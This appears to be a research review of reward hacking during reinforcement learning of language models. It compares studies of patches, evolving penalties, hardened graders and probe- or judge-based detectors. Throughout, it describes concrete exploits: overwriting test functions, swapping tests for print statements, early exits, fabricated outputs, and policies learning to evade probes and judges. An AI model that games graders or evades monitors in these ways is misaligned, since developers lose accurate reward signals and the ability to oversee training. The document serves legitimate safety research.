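The bonus is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 otherwise. The rank runs from 0 for the lowest-scoring permitted plan in the group to 1 for the highest. Suppose one plan of six violates a patch and none of the other five sets a record. If the ranks are evenly spaced, the best plan earns 1.5, the group averages 0.83, and the best plan's advantage is +0.67. That advantage would be the same even if the patches had cut the plan's score to a tenth of the record. If the best plan did set a record, it would earn 2 and its advantage would be +1.08. The incentive to find the next exploit therefore doesn't fade as patches accumulate, and training reinforces an honest plan only if it scores well against the exploits in its group.

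The main measure is recall, the share of missing amendments whose loophole at least one plan exploited. The researchers compared the trained policy with the same model left untrained, and each produced 60 plans per rule system.

| Training | New patches in the prompt | Real rules | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| None | After each round | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
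| Yes | After each round | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Yes | None | Not run | Not run | Not run |

Training raised recall on real rules by 18 percentage points compared with an untrained model that had its own growing patch list. Four other open models trained the same way recovered 46–52% of the real loopholes. The last row of the table matters most here because, without a policy trained on unpatched rules, the experiment cannot isolate how patching affects a policy that is learning.

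Recall would also be an awkward measure for that comparison, because it measures the variety of exploits found during a run, not how often the policy hacks or how readily it would hack elsewhere. An unpatched policy can keep earning reward from one good exploit, so it would probably find fewer kinds of loophole even if it hacked in every rollout.

Memory of pretraining data may explain part of the result on real rules. In a scenario about drug patents, the patches written during training followed the order of reforms made in 2003 and 2013, then moved on to proposals that were still not law in 2026. All of these could have appeared in the model's pretraining data. In the invented worlds, where such knowledge is less useful, the trained model's recall was only about one percentage point higher than that of the untrained model with patches, and both did worse than the untrained model without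 patches.

### How much did the policy learn?

The patches changed which exploits appeared, but much of the change required no training. The researchers sorted the strategies for the real rules into ten categories. Exploits that get round a numerical threshold account for 35% of the labels for the untrained model without patches, 51% for the untrained model with patches, and 50% for the trained policy. So the shift towards thresholds probably came from reading the patches or from working in rounds, not from the training updates.

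Training did not much change the quality of the exploits on real rules either. A judging model rated each strategy's specificity and feasibility from 1 to 4, and the trained policy's averages were within 0.02 of those for the untrained model with patches. On the planted loopholes and in the invented worlds, training raised average specificity by 0.3–0.4 and average feasibility by 0.1–0.2.

One test of training-time defences resembled a repeated rollback. All the learning took place in a removable adapter, which the researchers reset every three rounds while leaving the patches in the prompt. Average recall over three high-stakes scenarios was 0.67, compared with 0.70 in the ordinary runs, a difference of one amendment in thirty. In those scenarios, at least, the policy hardly needed to accumulate skill over more than three updates.

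The other defences had small effects too. Penalties for drifting from the original model left average recall between 0.67 and 0.73. Sampling less randomly lowered it to 0.57 at the lowest setting, and sampling more randomly raised it to 0.80. The differences are too small, and three scenarios too few, to rank the defences reliably, but none came close to stopping the exploits.

In a further test, the researchers multiplied the points deducted for bad outcomes by factors from 0 to 20. Larger deductions delayed the first successful exploit but had little effect on the final recall, and even at a factor of 20 the policy found most of the historical loopholes. This is weaker evidence against penalties than it may seem, because the deductions applied to consequences such as a suspended account, and a plan that exploited a loophole without triggering any of them lost nothing. Also, the reward depends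 on rank, so a larger deduction changes a plan's reward only if it changes the order of the plans or whether a plan sets a record.

### Do the exploits get subtler?

The researchers' main claim about patching is that it drives the policy towards subtler exploits. They extended training to 100 rounds on five sets of real rules:

| Rules | Distinct exploits | Patches at the end | Round with the best score | Plans that passed in the last round |
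|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

New exploits appeared throughout, and the researchers report that later plans often kept the mechanism of a patched exploit while sounding more compliant. They give the drug-patent and credit-card rules as examples. They do not report a subtlety score that rises with the number of patches.

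The same runs also suggest that the patches worked. Scores mostly peaked early and then fell. With six plans per round, the last column amounts to one plan in thirty passing. If a pass means that the plan complied with the patches, as it seems to, the patches were by then stopping nearly every plan. The policy learns nothing from a round in which all six plans fail.

Successful exploits would look subtler over time even if the policy did not change, because the patches remove the obvious ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of a policy's exploits are subtle and that patches stop 95% of the others. The subtle ones then make up 69% of the exploits that still succeed, although the policy produces the same mixture as before and its total number of successes has fallen by about 85%. In this experiment the policy could also read each patch, so it could adjust the wording of its next plan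 without having learned anything from earlier rounds. To show that training makes exploits subtler, the researchers would have needed to run the untrained model for 100 rounds as well.

The patches were also fairly weak. The researchers judged that patches written by the language model closed the wider family of exploits only moderately well, and that many blocked the visible way of earning points but left the mechanism behind it in place. The text filter for exit commands had a similar weakness. The results of the long runs may therefore apply more to narrow patches than to patching in general.

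Human annotators also found that the judging model reported false matches. Two annotators agreed on whether a plan exploited a particular loophole in 83 of 100 cases. The judging model reported a match in 36 of those 83 cases, and the annotators rejected 12 of the 36. It repeatedly counted plans that obeyed an amendment as exploits. For example, an amendment to data-protection rules banned pre-ticked consent boxes, and the model counted a plan to remove such boxes as an exploit. According to the researchers, plans like this typically appeared after an earlier version had used the loophole and prompted a patch. The policy had therefore started to comply, which is consistent with the prediction of decline. The researchers argue, reasonably, that recall is unaffected because the earlier exploit had already counted, but this does not support a claim that hacking continues after patches. They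 also say that most of the plans that matched no historical amendment were ordinary compliance that happened to earn points.

Another test pooled exploits from all the methods. In each of five rounds, the researchers closed the most common remaining loophole and checked which exploits still worked. Exploits from the trained policy survived markedly longer than those from an evolutionary search, in which a language model combined and mutated plans without any training. Closing a loophole from either source took about the same number of patches on average. In the airline scenario, the evolutionary search had added invented technology such as "biometric mimicry" to a familiar ticketing trick, so patching the trick would stop many plans that looked different. Because both methods had faced patches, the test compares two ways of searching rather than training with and without patches.

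The transfer test is this experiment's best evidence for general hacking. The lead of more than 15 percentage points mentioned earlier implies that the best checkpoint trained on real rules recovered at least 67% of the planted loopholes in each unfamiliar set, more than the untrained model did in either. Training in this loop apparently made the policy better at finding loopholes in rules it had never trained on. But the best checkpoint was chosen from several by its score on this same test, which inflates the result, and training on the same rules without patches might have improved the policy just as much.

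The researchers also grouped 781 of the trained policy's strategies into 167 abstract patterns and found that 23 of these patterns recurred in unrelated areas of regulation. They take this as a sign of reusable skill. The untrained model might have shown the same patterns, since tricks such as staying just under a threshold are common knowledge.

### Penalties that come and go

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, did train a policy without patches for comparison. Their grader was a preference reward model, which learns from pairs of responses to predict which one people would prefer. They trained a model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. In one arm, the reward model's score was the whole reward. The other used their method,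 Dynalize, in which

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of active penalties triggered

Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 rollouts and looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to score highly. It can add one penalty at a time, and only if it finds the pattern in responses to at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every rollout against the active penalties. A penalty expires when none of the sampled rollouts in a step triggers it. The policy never sees the penalties, so it cannot read a patch and find a way to evade it, as the policy in SocioHack can.

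This procedure patches common behaviours first, as frequency-dependent patching should. If a habit appears in 10% of rollouts regardless of the prompt, there is about an 84% chance that it appears under two different prompts among the 32 rollouts. At 1%, the chance is only 4%. But a run includes about 40 readings, so a recognisable habit that stayed at 1% would still have an 80% chance of meeting this two-prompt condition at some point.

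Baldo and colleagues evaluated the policies on separate benchmarks. The counselling benchmark rates conversations with simulated patients from 1 to 6, and the story benchmark has a maximum score of 100.

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Average over steps 150–200 | Final score | Reward model's average over steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
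| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while the benchmark score fell from its peak. Adding the penalties lowered the reward model's score but improved the benchmark results. The penalties slowed the later decline but did not fully stop it. The counselling score still fell 0.12 from its peak, compared with 0.32 without penalties.

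The language model that proposed the penalties also judged the benchmark, so Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the counselling conversations again. Over the last 50 steps, these models scored the conversations 0.46 and 0.64 points higher with the penalties than without, compared with 0.45 from the original judge. The comparison still rests on one run with the penalties and one without. About half of the gain came from the criterion that marks down repetitive and formulaic replies, where the largest gain would be expected given what the penalties targeted. The other four criteria improved by 0.19 to 0.35.

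### Which habits vanished

The counselling run produced 20 penalties. Grouping them by their descriptions gives this history:

| Habit | Steps at which penalties began |
|---|---|
| Telling patients what their experience means | 5 |
| Piling up, hedging or overcomplicating questions | 15, 37, 97, 112 |
| Explaining unasked why a technique works or a symptom matters | 25, 57, 102, 162, 177 |
| Restating what the patient said at length | 30, 117 |
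| Opening with filler | 47 |
| Commenting on the conversation itself | 62 |
| Turning to future plans unasked | 72 |
| Adding a disclaimer before an observation | 87 |
| Breaking up sentences with dashes | 152 |
| Reassuring patients unasked about a technique | 167, 182 |
| Giving overly detailed instructions | 187 |

Several of the most common habits, including interpreting the patient's experience, stacking questions and opening with filler, became much less frequent after their penalties began. They never disappeared, and their penalties stayed active to the end. The habits penalised between steps 152 and 182 were rarer and vanished within a few steps, and their penalties lapsed.

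Some habits may have persisted because they raised the reward model's score by more than 0.5 on average, which would leave a net gain in reward despite the penalty. Plain policy gradient also removes behaviours slowly once they are rare. Counsellors sometimes naturally ask two questions at once, so some of the remaining cases may not be hacking.

New penalties appeared at nearly the same rate, with eleven in the first 100 steps and nine in the second 100. Five of the 20 were for unrequested explanations, although a further check was supposed to reject any penalty that overlapped with an active one. The earlier penalties may have lapsed before the explanations returned, or the policy may have shifted to kinds of explanation that they did not cover. A clearer case comes from the story-writing run, where a penalty for excessive length began at step 25 and lapsed, and the language model had to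 reinstate it at step 45. Removing a penalty when its exploit seems to be gone can therefore reopen the loophole.

Without penalties, over 90% of the policy's counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 habits by the end of training, and the average reply showed more than four, almost three times as many as at the start. With penalties, the average was below two. The share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60% without penalties. With penalties, it rose in the same way until one of them covered such openings. By the end of training, almost every story the unpenalised policy wrote contained the word "galactic".

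A habit that has spread this far is hard to penalise, because a penalty has no effect on a group in which every response triggers it. When 99% of responses show the habit, about 85% of groups of sixteen consist entirely of such responses, which is another reason to act early.

When the policy held longer conversations with a simulated patient, benchmark scores again declined under the reward model alone and stayed high with penalties. The reward model's input now included the policy's earlier replies, so it could have given repetition lower scores, but the policy still learned some of the same habits.

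### Repairing the reward model

Baldo and colleagues also tried a more thorough repair, retraining the reward model on its original 30,000 or so examples plus about 15,000 new pairs that they built. Each new pair matched a good response that triggered no penalties with a response that triggered at least one. When they trained with the new reward model alone, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward continued to climb.

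They ran Dynalize again with the new reward model and found 15 penalties, which they describe as mostly different from the first set. The descriptions suggest more overlap, since at least six closely match earlier ones, including stacked questions, lengthy restatements and explanations of clinical reasons. The retraining had reduced the reward for these habits too little, or only for some versions of them. Others were new, such as ending a conversation with a single curt word. The first reward model had favoured long replies, so the curt endings may be a side effect of the retraining.

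The renewed hacking shows that the repaired grader still had loopholes. It isn't evidence that the repair taught the policy to hack, because Baldo and colleagues started a new training run with a policy that had not been exposed to the old reward model's weaknesses. Their experiment therefore also differs from patching a grader in the middle of a run.

Dynalize does not test for a general hacking tendency either, because Baldo and colleagues did not measure how the final policies behaved under an unfamiliar grader. A general strategy would also be of little use in this set-up, because the policy cannot inspect the reward model or look for what it fails to check. The policy can only drift towards whatever kinds of response score well. The result supports the prediction that patches suppress the behaviours they target, but a policy with access to files and tools might have responded differently.

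### A rebound without patches

Without an unpatched run for comparison, researchers can easily mistake changes that would have happened anyway for effects of a patch. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, although no prompt suggested it. This loophole stayed open throughout training.

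Hacking still declined and then returned. In roughly the first ten steps, the models replaced the tests in many rollouts with assertions that their own code then failed. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems. They then went back to rewriting the tests, now with print statements, which cannot fail. Both models followed this sequence with all five random seeds.

A developer would have needed a run in which the loophole stayed open to safely judge the effect of a patch. Without that run, a developer who had patched the environment at step 10 could easily have credited the patch with the decline. If a new exploit had then spread at step 25, the developer might have concluded that the patch had selected for it.

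Wu and Tang attribute the rebound to a shortage of honest reward, and two tests support this explanation. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to hacking, while Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer and did return to it. In the second test, Wu and Tang limited how many of the 256 rollouts in each step could count as correct solutions in the update. Lowering the limit in stages from 50 to 10 shortened the honest period and made the rebound come earlier in both models.

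This fits the comparison of average rewards in the replicator equation. A test replaced by print statements earns 3.5 every time the program compiles. Phi-4-mini reached a 15% success rate when it trained without access to the tests, and at that rate honest work earns about 0.96 on average. Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts taught the models something that made their later hacking more effective. The equation allows a simpler explanation, that print statements were rare at the start and took about 25 steps to spread. Discouraging the failed assertions may also have held print statements back for a while, because both exploits begin by rewriting the same function. The share of print statements during the honest period would help distinguish these explanations.

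When given access to the tests after training, the models that had trained without the loophole hacked in 2.5% and 1.9% of rollouts, compared with 99.9% and 78.9% for the models that had trained with it. Closing the loophole before training therefore prevented nearly all of this hacking, which is consistent with the results of Lu and colleagues' early repairs. Neither result shows what a patch at step 30 would have done.

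Wu and Tang also tested a penalty based on the model's internal activity. From pairs of sentences that differed in whether the speaker took an illegitimate shortcut, they worked out a direction in the model's internal representations. They then scored each rollout along this direction and reduced its reward if it scored above its group's average. In the more effective version, such a rollout kept the fraction

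1 − α σ(z)

of its reward, where z is its distance above the average in standard deviations and σ(z) lies between 0.5 and 1. With α at 1, a hack could keep up to half its reward, or 1.75, which is still more than honest work earned on average. With α at 2, it kept nothing or went negative. Phi-4-mini's hacking rate after training dropped from 84.0% to 24.9% between those two settings. The penalty worked much better once it made hacking clearly less profitable than honest work, but hacks that scored below their group's average escaped it.

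### What the three designs can test

The experiments differ in ways that limit what each can say about the two predictions:

| Study | Changes during training | Could the policy read them? | Training without patches | Test on unfamiliar loopholes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* | A written patch after each exploit | Yes | None | Yes, but only after training with patches |
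| Baldo and colleagues | Penalties added and retired | No | Yes | None |
| Wu and Tang | None | No patches to read | Yes | None |

Only Baldo and colleagues provide direct evidence that patching reduces hacking, and only for habits that their language model could recognise. SocioHack's transfer test provides some evidence that patching selects for more general hacking, but because of the missing arm, we can't tell how much of the transfer came from patching. Its rank-based reward also biases the experiment towards continued hacking.

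The untrained model with a growing patch list is a useful control for SocioHack, but it cannot replace a policy trained without patches. Like other repair loops that never update the attacker, it shows which loopholes remain but not what training selects for.

Small additions would make these experiments more informative. The SocioHack researchers could train a second policy on the same real rules without new patches, then test both policies on the planted loopholes after the same number of updates. They would also need to base the reward on the points themselves, so that patches could remove the benefit of exploits. Baldo and colleagues could train both of their final counselling policies on the repaired reward model without penalties. If the policy previously trained with penalties learned to exploit the repaired model sooner, that would be evidence of selection for more general hacking.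 If it took longer, the penalties would have given some protection against more than the habits they targeted.

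## Experiments on incomplete repairs and imperfect detection

In the worked model, general hacking dies out only if patches lower its reward below that of honest work. How much real patches lower it depends on how many loopholes they leave open and how many exploits go undetected, both of which researchers have measured.

### Attacks on graders before and after repair

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, first told three leading models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks without doing the work. The models saw the task descriptions but not the graders, and they succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. Many of these tasks had several loopholes. One task required a virtual display with three screen resolutions, and the models passed it with fake software packages, a fake process or a fake copy of the program that reports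 the resolutions, so patching one of these loopholes would leave the other two open.

The researchers then built a loop with three roles. A hacker gets up to three attempts to earn full reward without solving the task. If it succeeds, a fixer edits the grader to block that exploit. A solver then tries the task honestly, and the patch stays only if the solver passes. The loop ends when the hacker fails or after ten rounds. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the hacker and the fixer, and the hacker could read the grader's code. The researchers tested the results with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could not read the code.

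Because the hacker's weights never change, the loop measures the supply of loopholes that a given attacker can find (roughly g in the worked model). It does not test whether patches select for general hacking.

| Share of attempts that passed | KernelBench, before and after | Terminal Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Known exploits | 62% → 0% | 50% → 39% |
| Attacker's own exploits | 76% → 0% | 39% → 17% |
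| Honest attempts | 98% → 98% | 76% → 65% |

In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors. All the tasks in this experiment use the same grading code, which compiles each program, checks its output and times it, so a patch made in response to an attack on one task protects every other task. The researchers stored these patches in a shared pool. The final grader for the task they tested contained patches from 13 other tasks and none from its own. Terminal Bench, a collection of varied command-line tasks, has separate tests for each task and shares only some surrounding code, so most patches help only the task the fixer wrote them for.

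Shared code explains only part of the gap. When the hacker could not read the grader, pooling patches cut the success rate of known exploits on KernelBench from 52% to 6%. But when the hacker could read it, the rate was already 2% without pooling. The known exploits on Terminal Bench also tamper with the software that the tests run on, which is hard to prevent by editing the tests.

Sharing can also spread mistakes. On KernelBench, the researchers saved money by replacing the solver with one stored reference solution. That solution never used a standard way of submitting code, so nobody noticed when patches blocked that method. The final grader rejected every honest attempt until an extra step relaxed the patches, which produced the 98% in the table. One fixer had corrected the problem on its own, but later updates from the pool overwrote the correction. After five rounds, known exploits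 succeeded 5% of the time under the strict patches and 41% under the relaxed ones. Much of the strict patches' protection had come from rules that also rejected honest work.

The effect of such losses on selection depends on how they change honest work's lead over hacking. On Terminal Bench, the patches lowered the success rates of both known exploits and honest attempts by about 11 percentage points, so honest work's lead stayed at about 26 points. Its lead over exploits that the attacker found for itself grew from 37 points to 48. However, the researchers had excluded tasks that their solver could not pass, and honest work would have a smaller lead, or none, on harder tasks.

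### Isolating the grader

In October 2026, several of the same researchers published a stronger version of the method in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). They also revised the audit to 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860. In Terminal Bench 2.0 alone, the count rose from 13 to 47 of the 89 tasks.

They first moved each grader to a separate environment and copied over only the files that the task asks for. Then they ran up to fifteen rounds of attack and repair. The table gives results for 102 Terminal Bench tasks, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as the attacker:

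| State of the tasks | Honest attempts | Attacker's own exploits | Known exploits | Attacker can read the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate grader | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Separate grader, one repair | 93.8% | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
| Separate grader, two rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| Separate grader, all rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

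Separation accounted for most of the protection against known exploits, because it removed the access that many of them needed. It barely affected an attacker that could read the grader, since such an attacker can look for answers that the tests wrongly accept.

The single repair drew on up to fifteen successful attacks, all on the unrepaired grader. Two rounds of attack and repair worked better because the second attack tested the first patch. On one software task, the hacker disabled a comparison function that the tests relied on. The fixer replaced the function, and the hacker found a way to overwrite the replacement. Later attacks fabricated answers, skipped tests and exited early, and each led to another patch. The hacker was a fixed model that learned nothing between rounds, although the sequence resembles a policy learning to get round patches.

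The last column may be the best guide to the loopholes that training could eventually find. An attacker with three tries at a hidden grader will miss many loopholes. A policy in training also starts without seeing the grader, but it makes thousands of attempts and learns something from each reward about what the grader accepts. On KernelBench, the final graders stopped every known exploit and every exploit that Opus 5 found unaided, but loopholes remained, and 81% of Opus 5's attacks succeeded when it could read the code. Zeng and colleagues leave using their loop in reinforcement learning to future work.

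### Repairs that block nothing

A patch can also fail to close the loophole. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked models to write wrong bug fixes that pass a task's tests, then ran each one beside the correct fix to confirm that they behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 found such a fix for 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%. Both models saw part of the correct fix, which a policy in training would not see, and without it Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%. The number of loopholes found thus depends on the model as well as on the tests, and a grader that is adequate early in a training run may not be adequate later.

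Rajan then had a language model write extra tests to block the exploits. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result in one run, 61.9% rejected the correct fix. In training, such tests would deny reward to legitimate solutions.

Another model judged whether each test would block its exploit. Across four runs, it said yes 92 times, and Rajan could check 61 of these verdicts by running the tests:

| What the approved test did | Number of tests |
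|---|---|
| Accepted the correct fix and rejected the exploit | 31 |
| Rejected the correct fix | 14 |
| Accepted both, so it blocked nothing | 16 |

In the run where the judging model's verdicts were easiest to check, it classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but only one was. The first version of the audit, from June 2026, relied on such verdicts and reported nine repairs out of eleven.

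Patches that block nothing add to the patch count but slow the actual rate of repair. If every second patch in the worked model's first schedule did nothing, working patches would arrive every 20 units instead of every 10, and the peak share of general hacking would rise from 85% to above 99%. A developer can catch these patches with little effort by running every new test on both the correct solution and the exploit. With these checks, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one public set of training data.

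Careful human repair leaves gaps as well. The maintainers of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan's attackers then made two attempts at each of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version, one blind and one in which they could read the tests, and still found confirmed hacks on 23 of them.

### Penalties through imperfect detectors

The experiments so far used fixed attackers, but others have trained policies while a detector looks for hacks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, compared acting on detected hacks with inoculation prompting, which tells the model to exploit a loophole during training and removes that instruction afterwards. The study used the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B in two environments. One let the policy overwrite the tests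 for its code, and the other gave partial reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The best methods allowed no significant rise in hacking and matched the performance of models trained without the loophole, but results varied between runs.

In a larger follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) got less encouraging results with simple penalties. They ran each set-up ten times and tried two kinds of detector: a judging model that reads the answer, and a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activity. With a standard penalty based on either detector, most runs in the coding environment still ended in hacking.

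The rewards in that environment are the same as in Wu and Tang's, 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing the tests, and they show how accurate a detector has to be. Suppose the detector flags a fraction q of hacks and a fraction f of honest attempts, each flag costs P, and honest attempts succeed with probability h. The average rewards are then

hacking: 3.5 − qP

honest work: 0.5 + 3h − fP

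Hacking earns less than honest work when

q − f > 3(1 − h) / P

| Penalty per flag | Required q − f if h is 20% | If h is 35% | If h is 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

A detector that correctly classifies 90% of hacking rollouts and 90% of honest ones has q − f = 0.8. With this detector and a penalty of 3, hacking and honest work earn the same reward when the policy solves 20% of its problems, which is where these runs began. At 35%, roughly the solve rate when hacking usually broke out, hacking earns 0.8 and honest work about 1.25, as Wong and colleagues also calculate. A penalty of 1.5 is too small even with a perfect detector. In the experiments, light penalties did not reduce hacking, and the policy learned to hack without needing to evade the detector first.

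These calculations assume that q is fixed, which holds if the detector's errors are random. Wong and colleagues simulated such detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed the real ones, although the real ones had been at least as accurate before training.

Real detectors make systematic errors, and if they miss hacks with some particular feature more often, those hacks earn more on average and training makes them more common until q falls. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of hard-to-detect hacks to easy ones grows at a rate of P times the difference in how often the detector flags them. A larger penalty therefore makes hacking less profitable but also speeds up selection for evasion. Wong and colleagues found that stronger penalties suppressed hacking better, but stronger probe-based penalties also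 came with more evasion. In the harshest version, where the penalty was large and grew with the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into producing only wrong answers.

With the probes, the policy first exploited blind spots that had existed from the start. Its internal activity changed in ways that lowered the probe's score only later, after hacking had become dominant. With the judging model, hacks increasingly contained material that made them look legitimate. The judge's accuracy fell by 43% in three of these runs, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30–34% on the same rollouts. A second judge is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears if it shares the first one's weaknesses.

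Several changes helped. Stronger judging models scored about the same as weaker ones before training but stayed more reliable during it. Discarding flagged rollouts instead of penalising them removed policies' incentive to change their internal activity, though policies could still learn hacks that the probe missed. Easier problems helped even without a detector. All ten runs on the standard problems ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on the easiest set. Doubling the length of the runs on the easiest set changed little, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some hacking rather than only delaying it.

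Wong and colleagues combined such changes in an environment that rewarded biographies for containing many facts, true or not. A standard judge had no effect on fabrication, while a stronger and more sensitive one reduced it by 86 percentage points. The best version with a probe reduced it by only 9 points. The probe had detected 68% of the hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as hacking rose sharply.

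### A detector with a known blind spot

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* shows more clearly what happens to the exploits that a detector misses. The experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles in which the model also returns the code that checks its answer. Every puzzle allowed three kinds of hack, and the detector recognised every hack of the first kind but none of the other two.

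Without a penalty, the first kind of hack spread to most rollouts. With a penalty, it disappeared, but a second kind grew from 1.6% of rollouts before reinforcement learning to about 26%. The penalty therefore reduced total hacking but greatly increased undetected hacking. A developer who relied on the detector would have seen a hacking rate of zero. The size of the penalty made little difference, as expected when q is zero for the remaining hack.

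*Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced these puzzles, reports that penalties based on whether a rollout was really a hack kept all hacking below 20%, and that larger penalties worked better. The two studies used different models, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but the difference in outcomes suggests that the shift came more from the blind spot than from the use of penalties.

The gradient-routing experiments also suggest why the second hack had stayed rare. The researchers' own method, the removable adapter, does not change the reward, so the first kind of hack kept earning reward and reached up to 38% of rollouts. The undetectable kinds did not spread. The researchers suggest that a policy already earning reward from one hack gains less by switching to another. The penalty removed the first hack, as a patch does in the worked model, and a second specific exploit that the model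 could already produce replaced it. This is selection for whatever the detector misses, and there is no sign that the policy became better at hacking in general.

The same researchers ran six toy environments with a model of only 135 million parameters. In one, the policy answered simple questions and earned a small bonus for each of four filler words, three of which the detector recognised. Without penalties, the policy used both detectable and undetectable words, but with penalties it consistently used the one the detector missed. Across the six environments, hacking rates remained high whether the researchers applied penalties or discarded flagged rollouts, and almost all of the remaining hacking was undetectable. The researchers chose environments where penalties fail, so the results show that a blind spot in the detector can lead to undetected hacking, but not how often it does.

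The filler words also show a limit of the worked model. Getting better at honest work can displace only exploits that a policy uses instead of that work. Filler words add a bonus to a correct answer, so a policy that gets better at the task still gains reward by using them.

### When hacking moves to what remains open

A partial patch is most likely to shift hacking to another loophole when the same task has several. Every arithmetic puzzle allowed all three kinds of hack, so blocking one kind left every puzzle hackable. If a task has only one loophole, closing it leaves the policy no other way to hack that task. A patch lowers the maximum possible rate of hacking only on tasks where it closes the last loophole the policy can use.

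Zeng and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how often repeated repair achieves this. Across three benchmarks, Opus 5 could initially exploit 295 tasks without help. After the repairs, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them. Some of those 201 tasks probably still have loopholes, because an exploit that works one time in five fails three times in a row 51% of the time.

Thaman's experiment, which tested models without training them further, supports the same conclusion. The most effective single repair measure cut exploits by 41.5%, less than half the reduction from all the measures combined. All 13 models, including two that had never exploited the standard tasks, exploited more when the tasks were harder but had the same loopholes. A partial patch that is sufficient on easy tasks may therefore fail on hard ones, where honest attempts earn less reward relative to exploiting the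 remaining loopholes.

A profitable loophole affects training only if the policy tries it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes training a policy against a judge chosen because hacking was expected. Without earlier training on the exploits, the policy produced them only 5 times in 76,800 rollouts, and hacking never became established.

A remaining exploit takes longer to spread if it starts out rarer. Suppose two exploits have the same reward lead over honest work. One starts at 1.6% of rollouts, like the undetected hack in the arithmetic puzzles, and the other at 5 in 76,800. The rarer one takes about 2.3 times as long to reach half of all rollouts under the replicator equation, and about 220 times as long under plain policy gradient, which could easily exceed the length of a run. Before relying on a partial patch, a developer could therefore sample the current policy on the patched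 tasks and check the rollouts by hand for other exploits. An exploit that appears in 1 or 2% of them needs its own patch. One that never appears in tens of thousands is less urgent, unless training on other tasks makes it more common.

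## Experiments on whether hacking becomes general

Patches can select for a general hacking tendency only if training can produce one. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* reports that hacking skill carried over to unfamiliar rules, but in the experiments with imperfect detectors, the model mostly switched to tricks it already had. Hacking can also be more or less general, and patches should affect each degree of generality differently.

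### Three grades of generality

A policy with a memorised exploit repeats one trick, such as exiting early, wherever the same loophole appears. A policy with a toolkit has learned many tricks and tries them on new tasks, but stops if none fits. A policy with a disposition to seek reward tries to work out what the grader rewards and then does it by any available means, whether or not it has practised anything similar.

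| Test | Memorised exploit | Toolkit | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task, same loophole | Hacks | Hacks | Hacks |
| New loophole that another common trick opens | Does not hack | Hacks | Hacks |
| New loophole that needs an unfamiliar trick | Does not hack | Rarely looks for one | Searches for one |
| Grader and user want different things, and either is easy to do | No consistent preference | No consistent preference | Sides with the grader |

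The last test involves no loophole, so it can detect a disposition to hack even in a policy that is bad at finding exploits. In the third test, a policy that searches for an exploit and fails gets the same score as one that never searches, so researchers have to read the rollouts to tell them apart.

A toolkit is a collection of specific exploits, so enough patches will block them all, even if the graders still have other flaws. A disposition is a general hacking strategy and can survive those patches. A high hacking rate on held-out loopholes could reflect either one unless researchers know whether the tricks were new to the policy.

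### The reward-tampering curriculum

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) gave early evidence that one kind of gaming can lead to another. The researchers trained a model in a series of environments that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. The first rewarded it for echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished tasks look finished. At the end, they gave it access to a version of its own code, including the part that set its reward.

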